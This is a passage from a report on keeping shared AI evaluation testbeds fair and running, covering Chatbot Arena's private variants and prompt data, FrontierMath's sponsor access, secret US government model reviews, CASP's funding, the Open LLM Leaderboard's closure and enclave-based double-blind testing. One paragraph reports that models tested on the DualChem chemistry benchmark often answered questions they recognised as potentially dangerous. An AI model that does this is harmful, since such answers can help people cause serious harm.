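Dropping the tasks removes exactly the ones on which A did better, so it isn't neutral. Dropping a task makes sense when nobody can write a fair check for it or when the saved answers are gone. Otherwise, rescoring uses more of what the operator knows.

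The last row shows the result if B's developer complains about the tasks that its system got right and the operator checks only those. A's score depends on whether the one broken task it failed is among those four. B stays in front either way, even though every repair was correct. OpenAI's choice of problems that its own model had failed would have the same effect on a leaderboard. An operator who gets a complaint should check all tasks of that kind, or a random sample of them, not just those in the complaint.

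Contamination would make the change larger. If B's model had known the expected details from its training data, its 4 correct answers would have passed the faulty checks, and B would have led the published result by 78 to 72. After the repair, A would still win by 81 to 78.

None of these leads is large enough to show which system is better, since a score near 80% on 100 tasks has a standard error of 4 points. But readers will notice that a different system is now first, and the operator has to be able to explain why.

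### What upkeep involves

The best-supported practice is to keep auditing. SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath both passed expert review, but later audits found dozens of faults in each. AI models have made these audits cheaper, and OpenAI and Epoch both used them to decide where people should look. On a shared testbed, the screening model would often belong to one of the competitors, which could bias the search towards faults that hurt its developer's scores. Using models from several companies would probably reduce this risk, but nobody tested this in these cases.

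Keeping every system's outputs is also well supported, since METR's records let it correct all its figures at once. METR needed only a list of passes and failures, but an operator who repairs a checking program needs the answers themselves.

The evidence on fault reports is mixed. The LessWrong user reported the unsolvable tasks to the maintainers of SWE-Bench Pro and got no reply, so somebody has to be responsible for answering. FrontierMath had a contact address and offered rewards, but most of its errors survived. A reporting channel probably works well only if enough outsiders can see the tasks. For sequestered data, the nearest equivalent would be paying independent experts to examine the items under a confidentiality agreement. Competitors who cannot see the questions can still report results that look implausible.

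A public change log takes little effort to keep. METR's log has a dated line for the March correction, and the full explanation followed 17 days later. Without the log, someone comparing a horizon published in February with one published in April could mistake the correction for a difference between models. No one has measured how many readers consult such logs, so the case for them rests on common sense.

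Running the old and new versions side by side for a time is also sensible. METR's page shows results from both versions of its task set, and because Epoch had scores from both versions of FrontierMath, it could say that the rankings had stayed similar. The length of the overlap is a matter of judgement, but with a rate limit like the one for NIST's face recognition test, four months would give every developer a chance to enter the new version before the old one closes.

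A stated rule for retiring tests has the least evidence behind it. OpenAI gave up both programming benchmarks without saying in advance what would lead it to do so, and an MLCommons working group decides case by case. One possible rule is to close a test once the best score exceeds the share of tasks that auditors consider sound, as happened with SWE-Bench Pro. Another is to close it once the leading systems score too near the top for the test to separate them. Either rule would be somewhat arbitrary, but fixing it beforehand would prevent competitors from persuading the operator to retire a test just because they had started to lose.

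## Case reports: unequal access and unpublished rules

Even when a test's tasks are sound, a company can gain an unfair lead if the operator lets it try more often, see more of the material or learn the rules earlier than its rivals. This can happen even on a platform that accepts models from any developer, and Chatbot Arena is the best-documented example.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a privately run website, opened in 2023, that ranks language models by public vote. A user types a prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the user picks the better answer. The operator, LMArena (now Arena), turns these "battles" into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each language model i a strength π_i so that i beats j with probability π_i/(π_i + π_j). On the site's scale, a model that leads another by 100 points wins about 64% of their battles. The site runs continuously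 on new prompts from users and has no fixed set of hidden questions.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed 2 million Chatbot Arena battles among 243 models from 42 providers, covering January 2024 to April 2025. They found that some companies entered unreleased models under code names, and could look at the scores and publish only the version they preferred. To count these entries, they collected about 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They attributed 27 private variants to Meta, just before it released Llama 4, and 10 to Google, and found none from academic laboratories.

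The counts are approximate because models sometimes misidentify their maker. Meta's count of 27 is a peak rather than a typical number, since its launch fell within the period. The abstract of the NeurIPS 2025 version, also titled *The Leaderboard Illusion*, keeps the figure but attributes it to "one provider".

Publishing the best of many scores favours lucky results. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one of their models to see how much luck affected the scores. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

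LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical copies' scores lay within each other's margins of error, about 20 points either way. This is true, but it doesn't answer the complaint. If two copies of the same model can differ by 17 points through chance, a company that is allowed to enter both and keep the higher score moves up the leaderboard without improving its model.

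The size of the advantage is harder to settle. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but their paper gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. LMArena objected that the simulated spread between variants was arbitrary, and estimated the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. A model with an 11-point lead wins only 51.6% of battles, a difference too small for users to notice. But if four models are within 17 points of each other, an 11-point gain could move a model up two or three places.

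LMArena also argued that fresh votes soon remove the effect of luck, and that helping companies find their best model is a good thing. Fresh votes do remove luck, but only after the launch, and a high rank attracts the most attention at launch. They also don't remove the advantage of a version that Arena's voters prefer but buyers never receive. Meta's Llama 4 entry was one such case. According to the operators' statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, it was customised to appeal to human voters, and Meta should have made this clearer. The operators released more than 2,000 of its battles for public review and added Meta's published version to Arena.

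### Who receives the users' prompts

Every battle also gives the companies data. A company that runs its model on its own servers receives every prompt LMArena sends to the model, while a developer whose model runs on another company's servers has to rely on public data or ask LMArena for a 20% sample.

Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) received 29.7% between them. The site also showed some companies' models much more often than others. A model from OpenAI or Google took part in up to 34% of a day's battles, while a model from the start-up Reka never exceeded 3.3%. Private variants add to a company's share. When Singh and colleagues increased their variants from one to three, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

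The prompts are useful because some recur, with about 7% of those from December 2024 repeated word for word in January 2025. To measure the benefit, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model on the same amount of data, varying the share that came from Arena. They compared each copy with a Llama model on 500 Arena prompts, using another AI model as the judge.

| Share of training data from Arena | Wins against the Llama model | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
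|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The model improved a lot on Arena's prompts but not on general knowledge. LMArena pointed out that no humans voted in this experiment, so it can't show how far a model would rise on the real leaderboard. It is still good evidence that the data helps with this kind of prompt, and that a company with more of it has an advantage.

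One of the disputed figures depends mostly on the definition of "open". LMArena objected that open models had 40.9% of the battles, not 8.8%. The paper's figure of 8.9% covers only fully open-source models. Adding the 29.7% for open-weight models gives 38.6%, close to LMArena's number.

The two sides also disagreed about whether the rules favoured anyone. LMArena said that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024, and that any provider could test as many variants as its capacity allowed. Since January 2025, it had counted nine unreleased models from Cohere, where most of the paper's researchers worked. This was two to three times as many as from OpenAI or xAI, though some of the nine were entries for the researchers' own experiments. Cohere had an interest in the outcome because it competes on the leaderboard, as the paper discloses.

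But Singh and colleagues write that they first learned about the testing of multiple variants in discussions with the operators that began in November 2024. LMArena promised in its reply that a future policy would "explicitly state" that everyone may test multiple variants. This suggests that the existing policy did not, and competitors who don't know about the permission get little benefit from it.

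### What Arena changed

The table compares Singh and colleagues' five recommendations with the Arena policy in force in late October 2026, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

| Recommendation | Arena's policy |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, with no withdrawals | Applies to public models only. A company can withdraw an unreleased model and receives its results privately |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | No fixed limit |
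| Retire the same share of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | No such quota |
| Choose battles that reduce uncertainty fastest | Typically the same chance for every public model, with adjustments |
| List every retired model | A public list |

The list fixed a clear fault. In 2025 the official list named 47 retired models, but Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles. A retired model keeps a score based on old prompts while the mix of prompts changes. For instance, the share of prompts in English fell from over 80% to nearly half in less than two years.

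Arena also made changes that the researchers had not asked for. In its reply, it had promised to mark scores as provisional if a company had tested more than 10 variants in parallel. Under its September 2025 policy (LMArena, 2025), Arena marked the score of any privately tested model as preliminary until it had enough fresh votes, but did not specify how many. Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), covers models that companies release early on the site. The company must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it intends to sell, and keep it accessible for at least 30 days. Arena removes the entry if the two models differ, a rule that would have caught the Llama 4 case.

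Arena also publishes a dated log of changes to its methods, the *Leaderboard Changelog*. An October 2026 entry explains why Arena redefined its score for how reliably agents use a command line. The old score measured how fast a model recovered from errors, so a model that made none got no credit. Companies learned of the change when it took effect, and many models' scores shifted. A July 2026 entry announces that Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards now count only votes from 1 July onwards, but gives no reason.

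### FrontierMath and its sponsor

Epoch AI gave OpenAI, one of the companies it ranks, access to FrontierMath's problems while keeping them secret from nearly everyone else. In early 2025, soon after OpenAI announced a record score for its model o3, the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* drew attention to the funding. Epoch replied in the comments that its contract had limited what it could disclose, and that it should have insisted on being open with the mathematicians who wrote the problems.

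Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* reports that Epoch approached several possible funders before it reached an agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them, and it can see the problems and solutions except for a holdout set. Epoch remains free to test any company's model and publish the results. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, OpenAI had many of the problems and solutions before it announced o3, and the only protection against training on them was a verbal agreement.

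The holdout set was supposed to allow an independent check, but it wasn't ready in time to test the o3 score in January 2025. On the Effective Altruism Forum, *bruce's shortform* pointed to a statement by Elliot Glazer, one of FrontierMath's developers, that the set didn't exist yet. The plan was for 50 problems, with OpenAI receiving the questions but not the solutions.

With 50 problems, Epoch can detect only blatant cheating. Suppose a model solves half of all problems of this kind, and Epoch compares its score on the 50 with its score on 250 that OpenAI has seen. The difference would have a standard error of almost 8 percentage points, so it would have to exceed about 15 points to be convincing. A company's 5-point gain from such access would be too small to detect this way.

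No evidence shows that OpenAI trained on the problems, and the company has denied using them to guide the development of o1 or o3. The access is valuable even without training, because a company that holds the questions and answers can privately test unfinished models as often as it likes and see which kinds of problem they fail. Competitors have to wait for Epoch AI to run their models. Epoch now states on its FrontierMath page that OpenAI has exclusive access to a subset of the problems, and links to a conflict-of-interest statement. The disclosure lets readers account for the sponsor's advantage but does not remove it.

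### Separate agreements with a government centre

The US government also tests leading AI models under private agreements, which NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) signs separately with each company. By October 2026, CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026, allowing the centre to test their models before and after release, including in classified facilities. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, often of models whose developers had reduced or removed the safeguards.

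Testing a model without its safeguards reveals more about what it could do if misused, and few companies would agree to such tests on a public leaderboard. But separate agreements make it hard for outsiders to tell whether one company gets more tests or more detailed advice than another. In June 2026, Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported, relying on unnamed sources, that officials had told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while the government implemented a new executive order, and to take down the announcement of the three agreements.

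In February 2025 the centre also agreed to do joint research with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for governments and private customers. Their first product, a benchmark called DualChem, came out in October 2026, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. It has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes, such as how to synthesise a protein. Scale tested about 30 leading models, which were generally right about half the time, and the best reached about 67%. The models usually answered questions even when they recognised them as potentially dangerous.

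Scale keeps the questions private so that no model learns them in advance. This resembles a shared testbed, since one operator tests many competitors' models on the same hidden questions. But FedScoop doesn't describe any procedure for a developer to enter a model, see the rules or dispute a score. Scale's private customers may also include companies whose models it tests, so the government should ask it to disclose any such customers.

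### The withheld framework

The executive order of June 2026 asked AI companies to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The White House finished the "voluntary framework" for these reviews by the beginning of August and kept it confidential. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or disclose who took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, nevertheless said his company had submitted Astra, and called the process productive.

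Protect Democracy, a non-profit organisation, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued four agencies on 1 September. The first release was 132 pages long and almost entirely blacked out (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). Later that month the two sides reached an agreement, but the administration still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

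The refusal came in a letter of 30 October, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises. The government had found 30 records with 60 pages and withheld all of them:

- The framework itself has seven pages and is dated 31 July.
- A draft executive order, also seven pages long, covers the legal authority for the reviews.
- The other 28 records are messages to AI companies that name the "trusted partners" cleared to use a model before its release.

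As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on whether the government may withhold them.

The government's two main reasons for secrecy are that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security" and that the lists of trusted partners come from the companies' confidential customer lists. Both are plausible for some of the material. A report on how far a model got in building a weapon could help someone who wants to build one, and a company might refuse to submit an unreleased model if rivals could read about it. A White House spokesperson, quoted in TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, made the much broader claim that the government needn't share information just because it isn't classified.

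The critics mostly accept that some details must stay secret. Homeland Security Newswire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* argues for targeted restrictions and against hiding which models the framework covers or what criteria reviewers apply. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether a company passed because its model was safe or because it had connections in government. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, makes the same point for the plaintiff and adds that this administration has already retaliated against an AI company. He has an interest in the lawsuit, but the risk he describes would exist under any president.

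The critics have the better argument about the rules, though their argument about the results is weaker. NIST's face recognition test has kept its photos secret for years while publishing its interface, time limits and conditions of entry. A weapons test is somewhat different, because publishing a precise pass mark might tell an attacker what the reviewers can't detect. That would justify removing the pass mark from the seven pages, but it would hardly justify removing the definition of a covered model.

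### Conditions for equal treatment

The cases suggest six conditions that a testbed should meet before it calls itself open to competing developers:

1. Same number of attempts: the limit applies to each company, and private trial runs count towards it.
2. Same feedback: every company receives equally detailed results at the same stage.
3. Same data: no company sees more of the test material than its rivals.
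4. Same notice of changes: every company learns about new rules and tasks at the same time, early enough to react.
5. Publication of every official result, including poor ones.
6. No private access for sponsors: paying for a test doesn't buy a look at it.

| Condition | Arena, October 2026 | FrontierMath | US reviews of unreleased models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | No fixed limit | OpenAI can test itself on problems it holds | Not public |
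| Feedback | Same kind for all, but more for those with more variants | OpenAI can check its own answers | Not public |
| Data | Companies with more battles collect more prompts | OpenAI has most of the problems | Not public |
| Notice | Public log, often on the day of the change | Public warning a month before the 2026 corrections | Rules withheld |
| Publication | Public models only | Epoch may publish, but nothing obliges it to publish everything | Not required |
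| Sponsors | Not at issue in the dispute | Broken | Government pays and doesn't compete |

Arena lets every company test as many variants as its capacity allows. The rule is the same for everyone, but it helps a company with 27 candidate models far more than a university with one. A fixed number of variants per company would be fairer, although a company that sells several kinds of model could reasonably ask for a separate allowance for each kind.

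Publishing every result probably does the most good for the least effort. A reader who knows that a score is the best of 27 can discount it. But companies may stop submitting unfinished models, which both they and the operator learn from. To address this, an operator could delay publication until the company releases the model or a fixed period has passed. Publishing every result hasn't kept vendors away from NIST's face recognition test.

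The data condition is the hardest to meet when companies run their own models, because their servers receive every prompt sent to those models. Arena could come closer to meeting it by giving every public model the same number of battles and releasing all prompts to everyone after a delay, with personal information removed. It currently releases only a fraction of them.

Denying a sponsor special access to a benchmark like FrontierMath makes it harder to fund, because the company has less reason to pay. Epoch had already tried other funders. Several competitors could share the cost so that none of them owns the problems. If a single sponsor insists on access, the operator should disclose that before anyone contributes a problem, and label the sponsor's scores to show that it had access.

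Government reviews could meet the first four conditions without publishing any results. A standard agreement for all companies, like the one for NIST's face recognition test, would state how many reviews each company gets, how long they take and what the company learns from them. If the pass marks have to stay secret, an inspector with security clearance could compare how the reviewers applied them to different companies.

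## Case reports: interruptions, lost funding and closure

In 2025, one of the oldest blind tests in science lost its main grant, and two public AI leaderboards stopped taking entries.

### CASP after its grant ran out

CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) has tested methods for predicting protein structures every two years since 1994. Like the weekly test CAMEO, it collects predictions before the laboratories' results are public. In the 2024 round, 110 research groups from 22 countries submitted over 128,000 predictions for 101 targets (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025, *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*).

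The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) supported CASP from 1994 to 2025, and *AI for scientific discovery is a social problem* credits this money with keeping it going for so long. The grant record, NIH's *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP)*, lists an award of $638,990 for fiscal year 2024 and an end date of 31 May 2025. If the grant paid about the same in both years of a round, each round cost NIH about $1.3 million, or $10 per prediction.

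That is cheap because other people do much of the work unpaid. In 2024, 56 groups donated the structures used as answers. Independent assessors judged the results, and a French-led project called MassiveFold computed thousands of extra models per target that CASP didn't have the machines to produce. The grant supported a centre at the University of California, Davis, that handles all the data. According to *Updates to the CASP Infrastructure in 2024* (Kryshtafovych, Milostan and colleagues, 2025), the centre registers participants, collects and schedules targets, checks the format of each prediction, tells participants about their mistakes, calculates the scores and publishes them.

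In 2022 the assessors of three new categories ran their own scoring software. By 2024 the centre had also taken on this work, which saved the assessors time but left CASP more dependent on a few people in one place. Losing the centre would have stopped the whole test, even if every laboratory and assessor had still been willing to help.

CASP's grant happened to end after the 2024 round was over and ten months before registration for the next one opened on 31 March 2026. CASP could use that time to find money before it had to serve participants again. A test that runs every week has no such gap, so a funding lapse of even a month would be noticeable.

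Google DeepMind reportedly provided stop-gap money, though as the developer of AlphaFold it has a stake in CASP's results. When CASP ran AlphaFold 3 as a control in 2024, AlphaFold 3 beat every participating group on the drug-company targets. CASP has some protection against a sponsor's influence, because many laboratories supply the answers and nobody may assess a category they compete in. But a sponsor can lose interest. DeepMind has since broken up its AlphaFold team, and Scientific American (2026) reported tensions within Google over AlphaFold's commercial returns. John Moult, CASP's co-founder, told the magazine that the breakup would have no serious impact on the usefulness of the team's work, since other groups had taken it up, but he was talking about the science, not CASP's funding.

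The 2026 CASP round went ahead. The prediction season was due to end on 31 August and was over by 11 September, and the results conference starts on 30 November (CASP, 2026). During the season, CASP (2026) counted 186 groups and 25,945 predictions. It probably counted each method as a group, so the fair comparison is with the 200 methods of 2024, and participation seems to have held up.

CASP's long-term funding is less certain. Its website footer still lists an NIH institute as sponsor, which could mean that NIH funding has resumed or only that the footer is out of date. John Jumper of Google DeepMind sits on its scientific advisory board, along with six academic and government scientists.

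Kryshtafovych and colleagues note that several earlier challenges had tested predictions of how drug-like molecules bind to proteins, most notably D3R, and that all of them had ceased. CASP took up the task in 2022, and in 2024 it obtained 233 new test cases from two drug companies, Roche and Idorsia. The new test uses different data and scoring, so its results don't continue the old series.

### The Open LLM Leaderboard

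Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download, ran the Open LLM Leaderboard for openly available language models. Anyone could nominate a model, and the company tested it on a fixed set of public benchmarks using its own machines. In March 2025, a post by burtenshaw on the company's site called the leaderboard "completed, retired, dead" and listed other leaderboards to use instead.

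The leaderboard had scored thousands of models. Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard Archive*, which covers only the first version, holds more than 7,000 public data sets. In 2024, Hugging Face staff told users that they had evaluated about 1,000 models in the previous month, and that a model with 70 billion parameters took at least 10 hours. Evaluating 1,000 models of that size in a month would have kept about 14 machines busy day and night. Most were probably smaller, but the evaluation queue never had its own machines. It ran on the company's research cluster, and staff put it on hold when researchers filled the cluster, as they explained in Hugging Face's *Queue is currently very slow*.

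The leaderboard's availability depended on how busy another department was. A company has good reason to put its own research ahead of free scoring for people who aren't paying customers. The computing cost may not be the only reason the leaderboard closed, since fixed public benchmarks also lose value as models improve. But the free test did become harder to run as it grew more popular.

Hugging Face limited the number of entries over seven days, and failed runs counted toward the limit. In *Removing FAILED models*, MaziyarPanahi asked the staff to cancel some failed attempts and learned that they had already used computing time. Counting failed runs is fair to other users, but it penalizes a developer for a fault that may lie in the operator's software. The TrojAI server's smoke test avoided most such disputes.

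The limit also apparently counted entries against a model's owner, whoever submitted them. In the queue thread, a developer complained of being unable to enter a new model because somebody else had submitted 11 of the developer's older ones within a week. A competitor could have used this to keep a rival off the leaderboard indefinitely. Nothing suggests that anyone did so deliberately, but any testbed that lets third parties submit a model needs to count the submission against the person who made it. NIST's signed agreements rule out this problem for face recognition.

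The old results survived, but users had trouble finding them because the old page didn't link to them. When Hugging Face replaced the first version of the leaderboard in 2024, one user who relied on the old table for work thought the company had deleted it. The reply in the Hugging Face thread *Archive of the last leaderboard* was that the blog post and the documentation both gave the new location. A later comment suggested that people were used to finding everything on one page and assumed that anything missing from it was gone.

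The archive includes the scores and records of who requested each evaluation. Because the models and benchmarks were public, outsiders can in principle rerun an old entry to check it. Few testbeds with sequestered data could allow this after closing.

After the closure, small developers had fewer places to have their models scored. Burtenshaw recommended Chatbot Arena first, but Arena depends on human votes and has room for far fewer models. On the old leaderboard, someone who had adapted a small model at home could get a score without asking anyone. Hugging Face's evaluation team now offers software and a guidebook on its *OpenEvals* page for people who want to build their own leaderboards. This spreads the cost, but scores from many separate leaderboards are harder to compare.

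### Closing a test with hidden answers

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research organisation, also closed its leaderboards that spring. According to a notice on Ai2's *Leaderboards*, the site would stop accepting submissions and become an archive in mid-May 2025, with past results still visible.

A closing testbed should publish its questions and answers as well as keep its past results visible. If the answers stay secret, nobody can score a new system after the closing date, and the series ends. Publishing both lets others continue the test and allows the outside audits that secrecy prevented, although developers may then train on the published material.

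Some operators can't publish their test data when a test ends. If NIST ended its face recognition test, it could hardly publish the photos of travellers and people under arrest. It would have to pass them to another agency under the same legal conditions or accept that no one could check the old scores. Stored submissions raise a similar problem, because a promise to protect a company's software doesn't end with the test. An operator should therefore decide what will happen to the data and software before the first entry arrives, while it still has staff and money.

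### Europe's facilities for single customers

The European Union's Testing and Experimentation Facilities for AI started in January 2023 in four sectors: farming and food, health care, manufacturing, and cities. The European Commission and the member states share the cost, with five-year budgets of roughly €40 million to €60 million per sector.

A company that has built a weeding robot or a program for reading scans can book a field, a hospital partner or a production line, along with staff who know how to run a trial there. Customers pay, but public money allows discounts, especially for smaller firms, within the limits that EU state-aid rules set on business subsidies.

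Each customer of these facilities gets a test suited to its own product and receives its own results, much as in the testbed that Huang proposed for US government buyers. The facilities don't rank competing products, so two weeding robots could be tested at the same site in the same month without anyone learning which was better. Many companies share the same fields and staff, but a buyer who wants a comparison would have to arrange one.

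The five-year grants run out around the end of 2027, when the facilities will need fees or new public money. They may find fees easier to collect than a shared testbed would, because a company will pay for a trial that answers a question about its own product. A leaderboard mostly benefits buyers and researchers who read it for free, and the companies near the bottom would be paying for a ranking that makes them look bad.

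### Staff cuts and the shutdown

NIST, which relies on annual appropriations from Congress, lost staff in the 2025 federal cuts. The government shutdown that October and November closed much of the agency for about six weeks, and its biometric test team did not answer web forms during that time.

The main services survived both. The face recognition test had already reopened on the promised date after a planned pause, and AITE opened the following July. Milder effects, such as longer waits or late reports, would be hard to see from outside.

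The shutdown also affected tests that depend on grants. UC Davis' *Federal Research Funding Executive Actions* records that in mid-November 2025 NIH was still setting new dates for grant applications and missed review meetings. Any test waiting for a renewal that autumn would have waited longer, even if the reviewers liked it. NIST's staff could return to work when the shutdown ended, but members of a university team whose grant has lapsed might take other jobs before the reviewers meet.

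### Missing service records

None of the main testbeds seems to publish a regular record of its uptime, queue times or running costs. The available information is scattered and includes NIST's ten-day turnaround figure from 2017, the live machine status on the TrojAI leaderboard, and comments about computing load that Hugging Face's staff made while answering complaints. CASP's budget is public only because NIH publishes its grants.

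Without dates of arrival and completion, nobody outside can tell whether a service has become slower since its staff shrank, which weakens any claim about availability. Fairness is also hard to verify, because NIST promises to test entries in the order they arrive, but a small company can't check whether a large one was tested out of turn.

Publishing these records would reveal nothing about the test data. An operator could list each entry's arrival and completion dates next to its score, and report each year how many days the service was closed and how much the service cost. The cost figures would help anyone planning a new testbed, who now has to guess.

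### Work that doesn't stop

CASP's daily work is the best documented, because its operators write a technical paper about it. In 2024, a single group's predictions for the drug-company targets could include more than a thousand models and take up hundreds of megabytes. Checking them on arrival would have overloaded the main server and blocked other groups' entries, so the centre sent these files to a separate machine and checked them after the deadline. Its staff then read the results and e-mailed participants about formatting errors. Kryshtafovych and colleagues call this procedure labour-intensive and prone to error, partly because participants kept sending new versions.

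For 2026, CASP stopped accepting predictions by e-mail and scheduled a trial run for automatic servers two weeks before the first targets. Both changes should catch mistakes before they reach a person. A help desk will still be needed, though, because each new kind of task produces new kinds of mistakes. The number of RNA predictions grew fivefold between the 2022 and 2024 rounds, and the centre had to build a new scoring system for them.

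Installing security patches is a smaller job, but each patch could shift the scores. An operator that runs strangers' programs still has to keep its systems up to date. If it installed patches once a month and ran each reference agent four times afterward, then at the prices Kapoor and colleagues paid, each agent would cost about $600 a year on their cheapest benchmark and more than $21,000 on the most expensive. Skipping the patches would save this money but make a break-in more likely.

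Hardware wears out or becomes too small more slowly. NIST, for example, replaced the TrojAI server's graphics processors partway through the programme. An operator on a short grant may never need to replace its hardware, but one that expects to last ten years should budget for two or three replacements and for the reruns needed to compare old scores with new ones.

Supplying data is the least predictable job because it depends on people outside the organisation. CASP asks laboratories for details of structures they expect to publish by September. In return, contributors can co-author papers about the targets, such as the one CASP lists on its 2016 round. Co-authorship costs the centre very little, and academics value it.

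CASP also needs different data as the programs improve. Single proteins are now mostly too easy, so the call for 2026 asked for antibodies bound to their targets, large complexes and other cases where current methods fail. A test can therefore run short of useful questions even when it has many donors. AITE gives its data providers an evaluation of leading models on their own problem, which may attract companies and agencies that have no use for co-authorship.

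### Ways to pay for a testbed

| Source of money | Example | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Annual appropriation | NIST's face recognition test | Free to enter since 2017, with an interruption in the 2025 shutdown |
| Research grant | CASP | NIH support from 1994 until the grant ended in May 2025 |
| Membership dues | MLCommons | Tests have continued, with large members shaping the rules |
| User fees | EU facilities, in part | Public grants still carry much of the cost |
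| Company sponsorship | FrontierMath | The sponsor received most of the problems |
| The operator's own budget | Open LLM Leaderboard | Closed in 2025 |

These examples show that each type of funding fails in a different way, but one example of each isn't enough to tell which source is the most reliable. Appropriations stop for everyone at once, but the agency and its staff usually remain. A grant can end on a fixed date even if the test is doing well, because reviewers compare it with new research, and keeping an old service running rarely seems as exciting as a new idea. Hanbury and colleagues described the same pattern in academic contests.

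Dues have worked for MLCommons because its members sell hardware and want results that customers trust. They would work less well for a test with a few rich competitors and many poor ones. User fees have the same weakness. If CASP had to recover its $1.3 million from the 110 groups that entered in 2024, each would owe about $12,000 per round. A drug company could easily pay that, but many university groups would drop out, and the test would lose some of the competition that makes it worth running.

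A sponsor can act faster than a government, which matters when salaries are due next month. The danger is that the sponsor is often one of the competing developers, since few other companies care enough about the test to pay for it. Sharing the cost among several developers reduces that danger, provided none pays so much that its departure would close the service.

A reserve would help whatever the source of funding. If CASP's costs are close to its last NIH award, about $320,000 would keep the centre open for six months, long enough to look for another funder without losing the staff. Many public grants make it hard to build a reserve, so a sponsor's gift might do more good there than in the yearly budget.

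## Pilots: testing when neither side may see the other's secrets

Even with secure funding, a testbed needs models to test, and companies rarely hand over the weights of their strongest language models. The operator can test through the company's API instead, but the company can then log the questions. AITE may also have to choose between risking its questions and asking companies to risk their models.

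Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, compare an API test with the SAT, the American college admission exam. Students remember few of the questions, so a leak does limited damage. But an AI system has to receive the full text of every question, and any copy could end up in later training data. The paper describes this as a risk and gives no example of a company that trained on questions it logged during an outside test.

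Evaluators have mostly relied on contracts and zero-logging, a company's promise not to store the prompts. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, write that such safeguards have long kept outsiders' prompts confidential. All three work for Google, and a testbed operator can't check the claim from outside. Even at a company acting in good faith, a prompt could end up in the training data by accident. An evaluator could also keep a test secret by running it on its own copy of the model's unencrypted weights, but Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, know of no company that has handed over a leading model's weights for this purpose.

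### Secret questions and public rules

Truong and colleagues divide a benchmark into content and design. The content includes the questions, the answer key, the rule for matching answers to the key and the scoring formula. The design is the ability the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it measures it. They recommend hiding the content and publishing the design. NIST's face recognition test comes fairly close to this. Scale AI's SEAL leaderboards reveal less, and Scale also sells training data to AI companies, so outsiders can't tell how closely that data resembles the test. The US government withheld even the design of its reviews of unreleased models.

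Their case for secrecy rests partly on economic models in which one party sets the rewards and another decides where to put its effort. In one model, the first party announces two possible sets of weights for its measures and picks one at random, which leads someone who dislikes risk to spread effort across all the measures. A testbed could announce, for example, that accuracy will count for either 70% or 30% of the score and speed for the rest, then draw the weights after the entries arrive.

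A secret formula would suit dated rounds better than an ongoing evaluation, where the first published ranking could reveal its weights. It also removes a safeguard of the common task method, which is that the metric is published in advance.

Publishing the test's design doesn't reveal errors in the answer key either, as FrontierMath showed. Someone other than the operator has to see the questions, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary.

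### How a protected machine works

Confidential computing offers a way around the choice between exposing the questions and exposing the model. It keeps data encrypted in memory even while a program is using it, inside a protected area of the machine called an enclave. On an ordinary rented computer, the owner of the machine could read everything in memory. With an enclave, a test could run as follows, according to Trask and colleagues:

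1. The chip's manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate that lets anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
2. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a fresh key and encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory.
3. As each layer of software loads, the machine computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the software changes.
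4. The chip signs the list of hashes. This signed report is the attestation. It includes a random number that the person checking it has just supplied, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
5. The operator and the developer each compare the hashes with those of the software they agreed on. If the hashes match, the operator sends its questions and the developer sends its weights, both over encrypted connections.
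6. The program runs the test, sends the agreed results to the agreed recipient and stops. The chip destroys the memory key.

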